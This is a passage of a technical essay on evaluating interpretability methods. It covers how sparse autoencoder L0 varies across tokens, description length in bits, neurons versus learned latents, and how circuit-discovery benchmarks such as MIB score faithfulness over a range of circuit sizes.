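A method that uses 32 latents on every token has no variance in its count and produces 496 pairs per token. The method that uses 8 latents on half the tokens and 56 on the other half has a standard deviation of 24, so it averages $(1024 - 32 + 576)/2 = 784$ pairs per token, with 28 on the short explanations and 1,540 on the long ones. A method with a constant count could use 40 latents per token and produce about as many pairs. With the counts that Naihin and Stambler report, 328 latents make 53,628 pairs and 122 make 7,381, so 2.7 times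 as many latents make 7.3 times as many pairs.

Counting every pair probably overstates the effort of reading an explanation, since most latents have little to do with most others. The formula is still a useful illustration, because variance in $L$ raises average effort whenever effort grows faster than in proportion to $L$. If effort grows more slowly, for instance because later latents are mostly variations on earlier ones, uneven explanations take less effort on average. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require timing people as they read.

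### Measures of the distribution

Several measures describe what the mean leaves out:

| Measure | Definition | What it detects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantiles or a histogram of L0 | the counts that 10%, 50% and 90% of inputs do not exceed, or the number of inputs at each count | wide spread, long tails, separate groups of inputs |
| Empty-code rate | the share of inputs with an L0 of zero | inputs that get no explanation |
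| L0 and FVE by stratum | both quantities within each group of inputs | kinds of input that get more latents or worse reconstructions |
| Paired differences | each input's L0 or error under one method minus that under the other | inputs that get worse when the average improves |
| Error at equal counts | the error when both methods must use the same number of latents on each input | a better dictionary, as opposed to a better allocation |

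Quantiles are easy to report. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* gives standard deviations and, where relevant, the minimum and maximum, along with the percentiles mentioned earlier. The maximum can be far above the mean. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with 1.5 billion parameters whose layers are trained to be sparse. Across about a million tokens, the largest number of nonzero values in a layer was often more than ten times that layer's mean. These values come from the model itself, not an autoencoder, but an autoencoder's L0 could have an equally long tail that would not be visible from its mean.

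BatchTopK and JumpReLU can give a token an empty code, with no active latents, because every pre-activation can fall below the threshold. The reconstruction is then the decoder's bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, which is the same for every such token. Empty codes also lower mean L0. If a fifth of tokens have empty codes and mean L0 is 32, the remaining tokens average 40. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plots the empty-code rate alongside mean L0 throughout training. It compares autoencoders that explain single tokens with others that explain the average activation of a whole passage, all with a BatchTopK budget of 128. The empty-code rate was zero at the checkpoints selected in the paper.

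Minimizing total error can produce empty codes. Suppose the earlier example also had a token C, with an error of $0.1 \times 2^{-k}$. Its first latent would reduce the error by only 0.05, while another latent on token A or B would reduce it by 0.125, so token C gets no latents and its unexplained share is 100%. This may be harmless, because a starting error of 0.1 means the activation was already close to the average. An empty-code rate is therefore more informative when reported with the error on the inputs that have empty codes.

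### Dividing inputs into strata

To find out which inputs get many latents, researchers have to group the inputs, for example by position in the text, source of the text or size of activation.

Lieberum and colleagues did this for position, using autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B and excluding special tokens such as the beginning-of-sequence marker. Reconstruction error was close to zero on the first few tokens and then rose rapidly. For attention outputs it was nearly flat after about 100 tokens, and for the residual stream it levelled off more gradually. For MLP outputs it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly. They suggest that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text, whereas MLPs do more local work, such as recognizing short phrases.

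Low error on early tokens could mean that they are easy to reconstruct, have small activations, or get more latents. Only L0 by position would test the last explanation. It can't be dismissed in advance, because in the sparse language model described above, the very first tokens had by far the most nonzero values, and the number fell steeply after them.

Lieberum and colleagues also compared the increase in the language model's loss across sources of text. The autoencoders did best on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues think the autoencoders did poorly on Europarl because the training text was mostly English. A researcher who plans to study multilingual text would learn more from the Europarl result than from the overall average.

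Any report of FVE within a stratum needs to state which variance is the denominator. For example, if two equally large strata have mean squared errors of 1 and 9, and the variance over all inputs is 100, pooled FVE is $1 - 5/100$, or 95%. If the activations in the second stratum have a variance of only 6 among themselves, FVE within that stratum is $1 - 9/6$, or −50%. Using the overall variance instead gives $1 - 9/100$, or 91%. Naihin and Stambler use the variance within each stratum, which is how their standard autoencoder could score −184 on the quarter of tokens with the largest activations while matching the method it was compared with overall. A negative score of this kind means that guessing the stratum's own average would have done better, but it is not comparable with the pooled FVE.

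### How evenly the active latents matter

Two tokens with 56 active latents each can still have very different explanations. On one, all 56 might affect the model's prediction, while on the other 8 do nearly all the work. Lieberum and colleagues measure this with what they call the uniformity of active latent importance. They first estimate each latent's effect on the prediction by multiplying its value by the effect of a small step along its direction:

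$$y_i = f_i(x)\;\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the score the model gives to the correct next token, relative to its average score over all tokens. Dividing each $|y_i|$ by their sum gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. The entropy of these shares is $S(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, and the measure is

$$r_{L0} = \frac{e^{S(p)}}{\|y\|_0}$$

The numerator is an effective number of latents. If 8 latents matter equally and the other 48 hardly matter, the numerator is about 8, so $r_{L0}$ is about $8/56$, or 0.14. If all 56 matter equally, $r_{L0}$ is 1. The lowest possible value of $r_{L0}$ is $1/\|y\|_0$, which occurs when a single latent has essentially all of the effect.

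In middle layers of Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found that the effect on the prediction "becomes more diffuse as more latents are active". The pattern was clearest in the residual stream and did not seem to depend on the size of the language model or of the dictionary.

Because $r_{L0}$ has a value for every input, researchers could also compute it by stratum and check whether the tokens with the longest explanations are the ones with many unimportant latents. A low value would not prove that the extra latents were wasted. The measure is based only on the prediction of the next token, so a latent whose information the model uses several words later can look unimportant. It also relies on a gradient, which describes the effect of small changes and can poorly predict the effect of removing a latent entirely.

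### Comparing methods input by input

The result for each stratum is still an average over many inputs. If two methods are run on the same tokens, researchers can subtract one method's result from the other's on each token and look at the distribution of the differences. In the two-token example, the uneven split raises token A's unexplained share by 18.75 percentage points and lowers token B's by 4.7. On a real dataset, the same calculation would show what fraction of tokens one method explains less well than the other, and by how much.

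Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. A token that is hard for one autoencoder is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Wang and colleagues use a paired bootstrap, which redraws the evaluated examples 10,000 times while keeping each example's scores under both methods together. Their intervals cover variation between examples, but not between training runs. In one of their checks, Delisle and Tan resampled both training runs and whole articles. Resampling whole articles is sensible because neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

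The same design works for latents. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares BatchTopK autoencoders with those from *Gemma Scope*. It matches latents that respond to the same single token, which gives 627 pairs. BatchTopK latents averaged 277.7 on a rank-based measure of how necessary a latent is, and *Gemma Scope* latents averaged 195.7. In layers 0 to 18 the averages were 323.8 and 111.9, so the difference in the remaining pairs must be much smaller or reversed. The overall effect was statistically clear but small (effect size 0.12, compared with 0.28 in layers 0 to 18).

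### Exchanging counts between methods

When BatchTopK has lower error than TopK at the same mean L0, there are two possible sources of the improvement. BatchTopK may give more latents to the tokens that benefit most, or it may have learned a better dictionary. An exchange of counts would separate them. This is a constructed test and not an established benchmark:

1. Run both autoencoders on the same tokens, with equal mean L0, and record how many latents each uses on each token.
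2. Run the TopK autoencoder again, but on each token keep as many of its largest pre-activations as BatchTopK used there.
3. Run the BatchTopK autoencoder with exactly $k$ latents on every token.
4. Compare the four errors.

With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | $k$ latents on every token | BatchTopK's counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK dictionary | 10 | 8 |
| BatchTopK dictionary | 9 | 6 |

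The original comparison is between 10 and 6. Within each column, both methods use the same number of latents on every input, so any difference comes from the autoencoders. The BatchTopK dictionary is better by 1 with fixed counts and by 2 with variable ones. Within each row, only the counts change, and BatchTopK's counts are better by 3 with its own dictionary and by 2 with the other. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes could be made, allocation accounts for 2.5 of the improvement of 4, and the dictionary accounts for 1.5. This split is approximate because each dictionary was trained with its own selector and may do badly with the other's counts.

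Shuffling BatchTopK's counts among the tokens would be a useful control. It leaves the mean and histogram of L0 unchanged but breaks the link between the counts and the inputs. In the two-token example, giving six latents to token A and two to token B raises the total error to about 4.02, compared with 1.0625 for an equal split. If shuffled counts did as well as the originals on real data, the variation in L0 would not be helping reconstruction.

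Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, came close to one part of this exchange while working on a different problem, how to replace the selector in existing autoencoders with a trainable function. For TopK autoencoders, they first replaced the selector with a common threshold, the average across tokens of the $k$-th largest pre-activation. This keeps the dictionary and approximately preserves mean L0, but lets the number of active latents vary by token. Before any retraining of the dictionary, a smooth approximation to the thresholded version came within 1% to 3% of the original's reconstruction error.

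Variable counts alone seem to have changed little in those dictionaries. This is weak evidence that much of BatchTopK's advantage comes from training with variable counts, because the smooth approximation adds some error, which could hide a small gain from better allocation. The counts also came from a threshold applied to a TopK dictionary, and BatchTopK's own counts might suit the tokens better.

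Yin and colleagues also prove that replacing TopK's choices with a common threshold adds an error of at most a constant times $\sqrt{k}$, provided the variance of the counts is at most proportional to $k$ and some further conditions hold. The constant depends on how widely the counts vary. The 8-and-56 method's counts have a variance of 576, or 18 times the mean, so a guarantee of this kind would be fairly loose.

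### Selective reporting

Defenders of the single average can reply that mean L0 is crude but everyone computes it the same way, whereas additional measures give researchers more ways to make their own method look good. Five measures in each of four strata make twenty comparisons. If two methods were equivalent and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Researchers could then report only the significant results.

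Researchers have similar freedom in choosing how to normalize a score. Wang and colleagues trained some autoencoders to predict a neighbouring passage instead of reconstructing their own input. Because this is harder, they divide FVE by the FVE of a reference predictor, and argue that using plain FVE throughout "does not constitute an apples-to-apples comparison". Their reference for neighbouring passages has an FVE of 0.677, so an autoencoder with an FVE of 0.60 would score 0.89. The adjustment is reasonable for judging how well an autoencoder does its own task, and they chose the reference by a stated rule. But a different reference would have given a different score, and this risk is much smaller with a measure that everyone uses.

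Comparing distributions also may not show which method is better overall. If one method is better on computer code and the other on ordinary prose, choosing between them requires weights for code and prose, and weighting each by its frequency gives an average again. Researchers can avoid choosing weights only when one method is at least as good in every stratum. Reporting results for each stratum still lets readers apply weights that suit their own use.

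Selective reporting is easier to prevent if researchers choose the strata before they see any results and then report all of them. The strata also should not depend on how either method performed. Suppose a paper compares a TopK autoencoder with another autoencoder on the quarter of tokens where TopK's error is highest. Some of those tokens were selected because TopK happened to do unusually badly on them, so the other autoencoder will tend to look better even if the two are equally good overall. Strata based on token position, text source or activation size do not have this problem.

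When researchers don't know in advance which strata are important, they can look for them in one part of the data and test them on another. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they searched for latents that detect kinds of reasoning. They fixed both the latents and their detection thresholds before using held-out text.

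## The case for measuring explanations in bits

Averages, percentiles and strata all start from a count in which every latent is one unit. A latent counts the same whether it comes from a dictionary of 16,000 or a million, and whether its value has two digits or eight. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes measuring an explanation by its description length instead, which is the number of bits needed to transmit it under a stated code.

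The argument uses a thought experiment in which one person sends activations to another, who must rebuild them to within an agreed error. The sender transmits the autoencoder's decoder once, then sends only the active latents and their values for each activation. Over a large dataset, the decoder usually makes up a negligible share of the bits sent. The best autoencoder is the one that meets the agreed error with the shortest messages. Statisticians call this way of choosing between models the minimum description length principle.

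A short description can still be unreadable, as a zip file is, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require "independent additivity", meaning that a reader can understand each latent separately and then combine the results. The cancelling latents that Delisle and Tan found suggest that a sparse autoencoder doesn't always meet this requirement in practice, even though its decoder simply adds each latent's direction to the reconstruction.

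### From latents to bits

With $b$ bits a sender can distinguish $2^b$ items, so naming one latent in a dictionary of size $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits. If each value takes another $B$ bits, then

$$\text{description length} \leq \text{L0} \times (B + \log_2 D)$$

This is an upper bound because a cleverer code could save bits, for example by giving common latents shorter names.

Under this formula, doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent. With 7-bit values, 32 active latents take 672 bits if the dictionary has 16,384 entries and 864 bits if it has about a million. So two autoencoders with the same mean L0 can differ by 29% in description length, and the larger one would have to average about 25 active latents to match the smaller one.

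Ayonrinde and colleagues use the bound to compare three ways of sending an activation from GPT-2. The first uses an existing sparse autoencoder with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. The second sends the activation's 768 numbers directly. The third uses a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so one latent is always enough.

| Method | Calculation | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
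| Sparse autoencoder | $65 \times (7 + 14.6)$ | 1,405 |
| Activation sent directly | $768 \times 7$ | 5,376 |
| One entry per sequence, as published | $7 \times 1{,}999$ | 13,993 |
| One entry per sequence, using the bound | $7 + 1{,}999$ | 2,006 |

The published figure of 13,993 bits for the extreme dictionary seems to be a mistake. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so naming one of $50{,}257^{128}$ sequences takes about 1,999 bits. The bound adds 7 bits for the value, but 13,993 is 1,999 multiplied by 7. With the correction, the sparse autoencoder still has the shortest description, but its advantage over the extreme dictionary shrinks from a factor of ten to a factor of 1.4. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance while the other methods lose nothing.

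The number of bits needed to send the dictionary itself is a better argument against the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in the dataset. At 7 bits per number, that dictionary takes 5,376 bits per token, however much data there is. The ordinary decoder takes about 134 million bits in total, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens.

At a fixed error, using fewer latents generally requires a larger dictionary, so the shortest description should lie somewhere between the extremes. To find it, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK autoencoders on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They tried many combinations of dictionary size and L0, all with a mean squared error of about 0.0150, and rounded the values to about 5 bits, which changed the error by only 0.0001. Small dictionaries with many active latents learned fragments of digits,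 and most of the bits in their descriptions encoded values. Large dictionaries with few active latents learned almost whole digits, but their descriptions were long because identifying the active latents took many bits. The shortest descriptions used latents that resembled pen strokes shared by several digits. A person would probably choose strokes too, which is encouraging, but this is one simple dataset, and the only evidence that the latents are meaningful is how they look.

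### Firing rates and very frequent latents

Giving every latent a name of the same length is wasteful if some are much more common than others. If a latent is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, an ideal code takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to signal that it is active and $-\log_2(1-p)$ to signal that it is not. A latent that is active on half of inputs costs 1 bit to signal. One that is active on one input in 10,000 costs 13.3. The average cost per input, including inputs where the latent is inactive, is the entropy

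$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Mean L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing rates. Twenty latents that are each active on half of tokens add 10 to it, and so do a hundred thousand latents that are each active on one token in 10,000. Signaling which latents are active takes 20 bits per token for the first group and 147 bits per token for the second.

Very frequent latents are common in practice. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents seem to reflect something the model represents on many tokens, although some researchers regard them as a fault in training and have added penalties to remove them. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's layer 25 activations and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. It learned far fewer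 dense latents than the original. Removing the subspace of an equally large set of other latents did not have this effect. Some dense latents track the position in a sentence, and others relate to the first letter of the next token. However, Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

Removing a latent that is active on half of tokens reduces mean L0 by 0.5. It saves only 1 bit for signalling whether the latent is active and, with 7-bit values, an average of 3.5 bits for its value. If several rarer latents have to replace it, the explanation could easily become longer. A penalty on frequent latents can therefore lower an autoencoder's mean L0 without making its explanations shorter in bits.

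Even this calculation overstates the bits needed for many dense latents. Sun and colleagues found that these latents tend to come in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions, because a latent cannot be negative and it takes two latents to cover both halves of a line. Suppose exactly one latent in a pair is active on any given token, and each is active half the time. Encoding them separately takes 2 bits per token, but 1 bit is enough to specify which half of the line the activation is on.

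Firing rates also affect which dictionary is best. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two concepts, A and B, that an autoencoder can represent with two latents. It could instead use three, with the third reserved for inputs that contain both concepts. The extra latent always lowers mean L0, because one latent then does the work of two. Suppose each concept appears on 10% of inputs:

| How often A and B appear together | Latents | Mean L0 | Bits to signal them |
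| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | three | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% of inputs | three | 0.12 | 0.685 |

When the concepts are independent, the third latent makes the description slightly longer. When they usually appear together, it saves about a quarter of the bits. Unlike mean L0, description length therefore gives a reason to stop splitting concepts into ever more specific latents.

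### What bits imply for variable budgets

The bound above is proportional to L0, so its average depends only on mean L0 and cannot distinguish method A (always 32 latents) from method B (8 or 56). The firing-rate code cannot distinguish them either, because its average length depends on how often each latent is active, but not on whether the activations are spread evenly over tokens.

A third code, which names the whole set of active latents at once, does distinguish them. There are $\binom{D}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ active latents from $D$, so this code takes $\log_2\binom{D}{k}$ bits. Going from $k$ latents to $k+1$ multiplies the number of possible sets by $(D-k)/(k+1)$, which shrinks as $k$ grows, so each further latent adds fewer bits than the one before. The number of bits is therefore concave in $k$, and varying $k$ around a fixed mean lowers the average.

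Naming two latents from a dictionary of 10 takes $\log_2 45 = 5.49$ bits. A method that uses one latent on half of inputs and three on the other half needs $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits or $\log_2 120 = 6.91$ bits, an average of 5.11. But the explanation must also encode how many latents it uses, which takes 1 bit when the two counts are equally common. This raises the average to 6.11 bits, so in this example the method that always uses two latents needs fewer bits.

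With a realistic dictionary the result can go the other way. For 16,384 latents:

| | Naming the latents | Sending the count | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 32 on every token | 330.3 | 0 | 330.3 |
| B: 8 or 56, equally often | 316.0 | 1 | 317.0 |

Method B saves about 13 bits per token, or 4%, although its explanations came out much larger when measured by pairs of active latents. The values take an average of 224 bits with either method. Neither a constant nor a variable count of active latents has a large advantage in itself. A variable selector will produce much shorter descriptions only if it can reach the agreed error with a lower mean L0.

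### Blocks of directions

Description length is most useful when methods have different kinds of parts. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups a dictionary's directions into blocks that switch on and off together. A block of three directions could represent a concept that varies in several ways, such as the orientation of a curve. An ordinary autoencoder tends to split such a concept among many latents. Counting each block as one part would favour blocks, since each carries several numbers, but counting those numbers instead would favour single directions, because an ordinary autoencoder can combine any of its directions.

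Fel and colleagues avoid choosing between the counts by adding up four costs:

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

Here $k$ is the number of active blocks out of $G$, and $\delta$ is the tolerated error. The other terms count the bits for the values $z$ inside the active blocks, for the remainder $r$ that the reconstruction missed, and for the dictionary, whose bits are divided by the $N$ tokens that use it. Including $r$ removes the unfairness in the GPT-2 comparison, since each method's total now includes the bits it needs to reach the same error.

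Naming directions by block takes fewer bits than naming them individually. Choosing 8 blocks from 4,096 takes 81 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 24 directions individually from 12,288 takes 247 bits.

Fel and colleagues set the tolerated error by gradually degrading the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, and checking how well simple classifiers could still use them. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until 20% of the variance was missing, while depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. At the 20% level, one kind of block autoencoder gave shorter descriptions than single directions for every number of blocks and every budget they tried, with the shortest at two to four directions per block. For another kind, the shortest descriptions came at one to three directions per block. They write that the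 minima are shallow and only the direction of the effect is reliable.

One of their three block methods has a variable budget. They matched it to the others by average number of active blocks and used that average in the naming term. This omits both the bits saved because of concavity and the bits needed to send the count, but the calculation for methods A and B suggests the error is probably small.

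### Neurons and latents

Researchers can use the model's own neurons, the several thousand intermediate numbers an MLP computes before producing its output, instead of learning a dictionary. Interpretability researchers largely moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. But when explanations are measured in bits, neurons have the advantages that their directions are already part of the model, so there is no extra dictionary to send, and that they reproduce the MLP's output exactly.

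In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE latents as the nodes of circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They scored each unit's importance on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring units, and measured faithfulness on 40 other pairs. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output entries to represent the model's own units, and circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those entries. With the usual method for scoring importance, circuits made of latents still needed somewhat fewer units than circuits made of neurons. Scoring with RelP instead closed the gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.

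Converting these counts into bits makes little difference for neurons and latents. Each layer has 14,336 neurons and 32,768 autoencoder latents, so naming a latent within its layer takes only 1.2 bits more than naming a neuron. The conversion matters more for error terms. Arora and colleagues let a circuit include an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a node if it scored highly enough. That node is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which would take 28,672 bits to send at 7 bits each, compared with 22 for a latent and its value. Both count as one node, so an SAE circuit that includes error terms can look far smaller than it is.

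The comparison became more prominent in autumn 2026. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured how many neurons matter at once in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

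That leaves 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer. Sending all 4,096 values at 7 bits each would take 28,672 bits, while identifying the 320 and sending their values takes about 3,850, not counting the choice of experts. The number of neurons falls by a factor of 12.8 but the number of bits by only 7.4, because the sender must also specify which neurons are in use.

The 92.2% also leaves out the shared expert, which every token passes through. inneratom-ai (2026) notes in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched. When it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

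inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to stay within that 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Whether larger models are sparser thus depends on whether one looks at the share or the number. Bits agree with the number: merely naming the neurons takes roughly 35,000 bits per token in the smallest model and a million in the largest.

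None of these codes counts the bits needed to identify what a unit means on a particular input. If a neuron has two equally common functions, the reader needs one more bit to know which applies. Tigges and colleagues find that most neurons have a single function or one that dominates. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If these results hold widely, the omission is small for most neurons.

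### Dependence on the code

Measuring in bits requires several choices that can change which method wins. For example, one autoencoder might use 32 latents from a dictionary of about a million, and another might use 40 from a dictionary of 16,384. With 7-bit values, the simple bound gives 864 bits for the first and 840 for the second. With 12-bit values, it gives 1,024 and 1,040, so the first explanation is shorter. The precision needed depends on the tolerated error. In the formula that Fel and colleagues use for values, reducing the tolerated squared error to a quarter adds about one bit to each value, while the number of bits needed to name each latent stays the same. A strict tolerance therefore favours large dictionaries with few active latents.

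Researchers also have to decide what to describe. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies description length to a network's weights. It splits the weights into components, and one setting controls how fine the split is. When that setting is zero, all the components merge into the original network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that short descriptions of a network's activations, parameters and computations are different goals, and calls the length of the parameters used on an input "merely a proxy" for the length of the computation.

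A shorter description may also be harder to understand. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove that requiring each latent to represent a single concept can never reduce the number of latents needed for a given error, and may increase it. This is because, as with TopK and Mutual Choice, an added requirement only removes options. They measure size by mean L0, but the same reasoning applies to bits. If two concepts always appear together on 10% of inputs, signalling them with separate latents takes 0.938 bits, while one mixed latent takes 0.469. How much the requirement increases the size depends on how often concepts appear together in the data, and the increase can be zero.

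*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides description length into an objective part, for an explanation's structure, and a subjective part, for matching its components to human concepts. The codes above measure only the objective part, and dense latents show that this can be small when the subjective part is large. Sun and colleagues found pairs of opposite latents in Gemma 2 2B that seem to stand for different things in different texts. In one text, a pair stood for casino facts and the search for a buyer, and in another, for healthcare and a press conference. They pushed the model's activations toward one latent or the other and asked a second language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the answer was "unclear" at most 5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came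 from other texts. At least one latent in each pair is active on more than a fifth of tokens, so signalling that it is active takes less than 2.4 bits.

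## The case for scoring circuits over a range of sizes

Training largely settles how many latents a sparse autoencoder uses, but researchers usually choose a circuit's size after scoring the model's edges. A circuit discovery method scores every edge by importance, and the researcher keeps as many of the top-scoring edges as they like. The same scores can give a circuit of 100 edges or one of 10,000.

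A comparison at one size partly tests the researcher's choice of size. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits for the names task with Mary and John. A circuit with 5% of GPT-2's edges, found on one arrangement of the names, had a faithfulness of −0.12 on prompts with that same arrangement. The method may have chosen bad edges, or it may do unusually badly at 5%. A result at one size can't distinguish these explanations. The paper also plots faithfulness against circuit size.

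Mueller and colleagues argue that the cutoff should not affect how methods compare. Their benchmark, MIB, scores each method on its whole trade-off between faithfulness and size.

### Two areas

Let $C_k$ be the circuit a method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the model's edges, and let $f(C_k)$ be its faithfulness, where 1 again means a match with the full model. MIB has two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

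Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) suits this goal. It is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. Others wanted to find every component that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. For this they can use the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), which is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1. The best possible CMD is 0.

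Computing either integral exactly would take infinitely many circuits, so MIB uses ten. They keep at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. Joining the ten points with straight lines gives the trapezoidal rule:

$$\text{CPR} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{9} (k_{j+1} - k_j)\,\frac{f_j + f_{j+1}}{2}$$

The sum for CMD is the same with $|1 - f_j|$ in place of $f_j$.

Some methods select whole components instead of edges, so MIB measures the size of every circuit in edges. A component counts as all of its outgoing edges, and half of a component's output entries count as half of those edges. This puts methods that select whole components at a disadvantage. On the names task in GPT-2, one such method had a CMD of 0.27, while the edge version of the same method had 0.03. Mueller and colleagues think this is probably because each component counts as so many edges.

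### How much small circuits count

Large circuits dominate both scores because the ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while the area is measured on a linear one. Two invented methods illustrate how much. The early method has a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size below 100%. The late method has a faithfulness of 0 with 5% of the edges or fewer and 1 with 10% or more.

| Edges kept | Total weight in the sum | Early method | Late method |
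| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% to 5% (six sizes) | 0.074 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10%, 20% and 50% | 0.675 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.250 | 1 | 1 |

The early method's CPR is $0.9 \times 0.749 + 0.25 = 0.924$, and the late method's is $0.675 + 0.25 = 0.925$. Their CMD scores are 0.075 and 0.074. The two methods would effectively tie on MIB. But anyone hoping to read the circuit would want the early method, because in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, it recovers 90% of the behaviour with 32 edges, while the late method recovers none of it with 1,600.

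The six smallest sizes together have 7% of the weight, so a method can fail at all of them and still score well. The full model has another quarter of the weight, and its faithfulness is 1 for every method. A method that recovered nothing until it kept every edge would have a CMD of 0.749, about as bad as random circuits in MIB, which score between 0.68 and 0.75.

Linear spacing would make sense if researchers were equally likely to want a circuit of any size, since CPR would then be the faithfulness they could expect. But hardly anyone wants a circuit with half of a model's edges. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, object that the step from 1% to 2% counts no more than the step from 50% to 51%, where nearly every method has already recovered the behaviour. They propose a circuit recognition score (CRS), which averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale:

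$$\text{CRS} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, f_j\}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weight $w_j$ is the spacing of the log sizes around point $j$, so each doubling of circuit size counts about equally. The early method scores about 0.91 and the late one about 0.39.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar pair of curves on subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One rose from the smallest circuits, while the other stayed at zero until circuits included about 1% of the components and then went above 1.

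| Score (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

A logarithmic average also requires an arbitrary choice of smallest circuit size, which can't be zero because zero has no logarithm. MIB's sizes span three factors of ten, from 0.1% to 100%. Starting at 0.01% would add a fourth and reduce the weight of all sizes from 0.1% upwards by about a quarter. So CRS reduces the influence of very large circuits, but the researcher still decides how much very small ones matter.

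Any average over sizes also hides where two curves cross. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compares a normally trained model with an adversarially trained one on the names task. The normal model has the larger area under the curve, 0.87 against 0.60. But its curve flattens out at about 85–90% faithfulness, so it needs 16,000 edges to reach 95%, compared with 2,000 for the adversarially trained model. The paper therefore treats the area as a measure of how much partial circuits recover, separate from the size of the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed faithfulness.

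### Faithfulness above 1

CPR and CMD differ most on circuits that do better than the model they came from. Models contain components that reduce their preference for the right answer, so a circuit that leaves those components out can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. Its faithfulness then exceeds 1. The excess improves the circuit's CPR score, worsens its CMD score, and doesn't affect its CRS score.

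The excess can be large. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition held on MIB. EAP-IG, a standard method that uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once, had a CPR of 3.20 on the names task in Gemma 2. This means that, averaged over sizes, its circuits favoured the right name more than three times as strongly as the full model did.

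The same method on the same task has a CMD of 0.04, which at first looks like near-perfect agreement with the model. The two numbers cannot describe the same circuits. The area between a curve and 1 is at least as large as the difference between the curve's average and 1:

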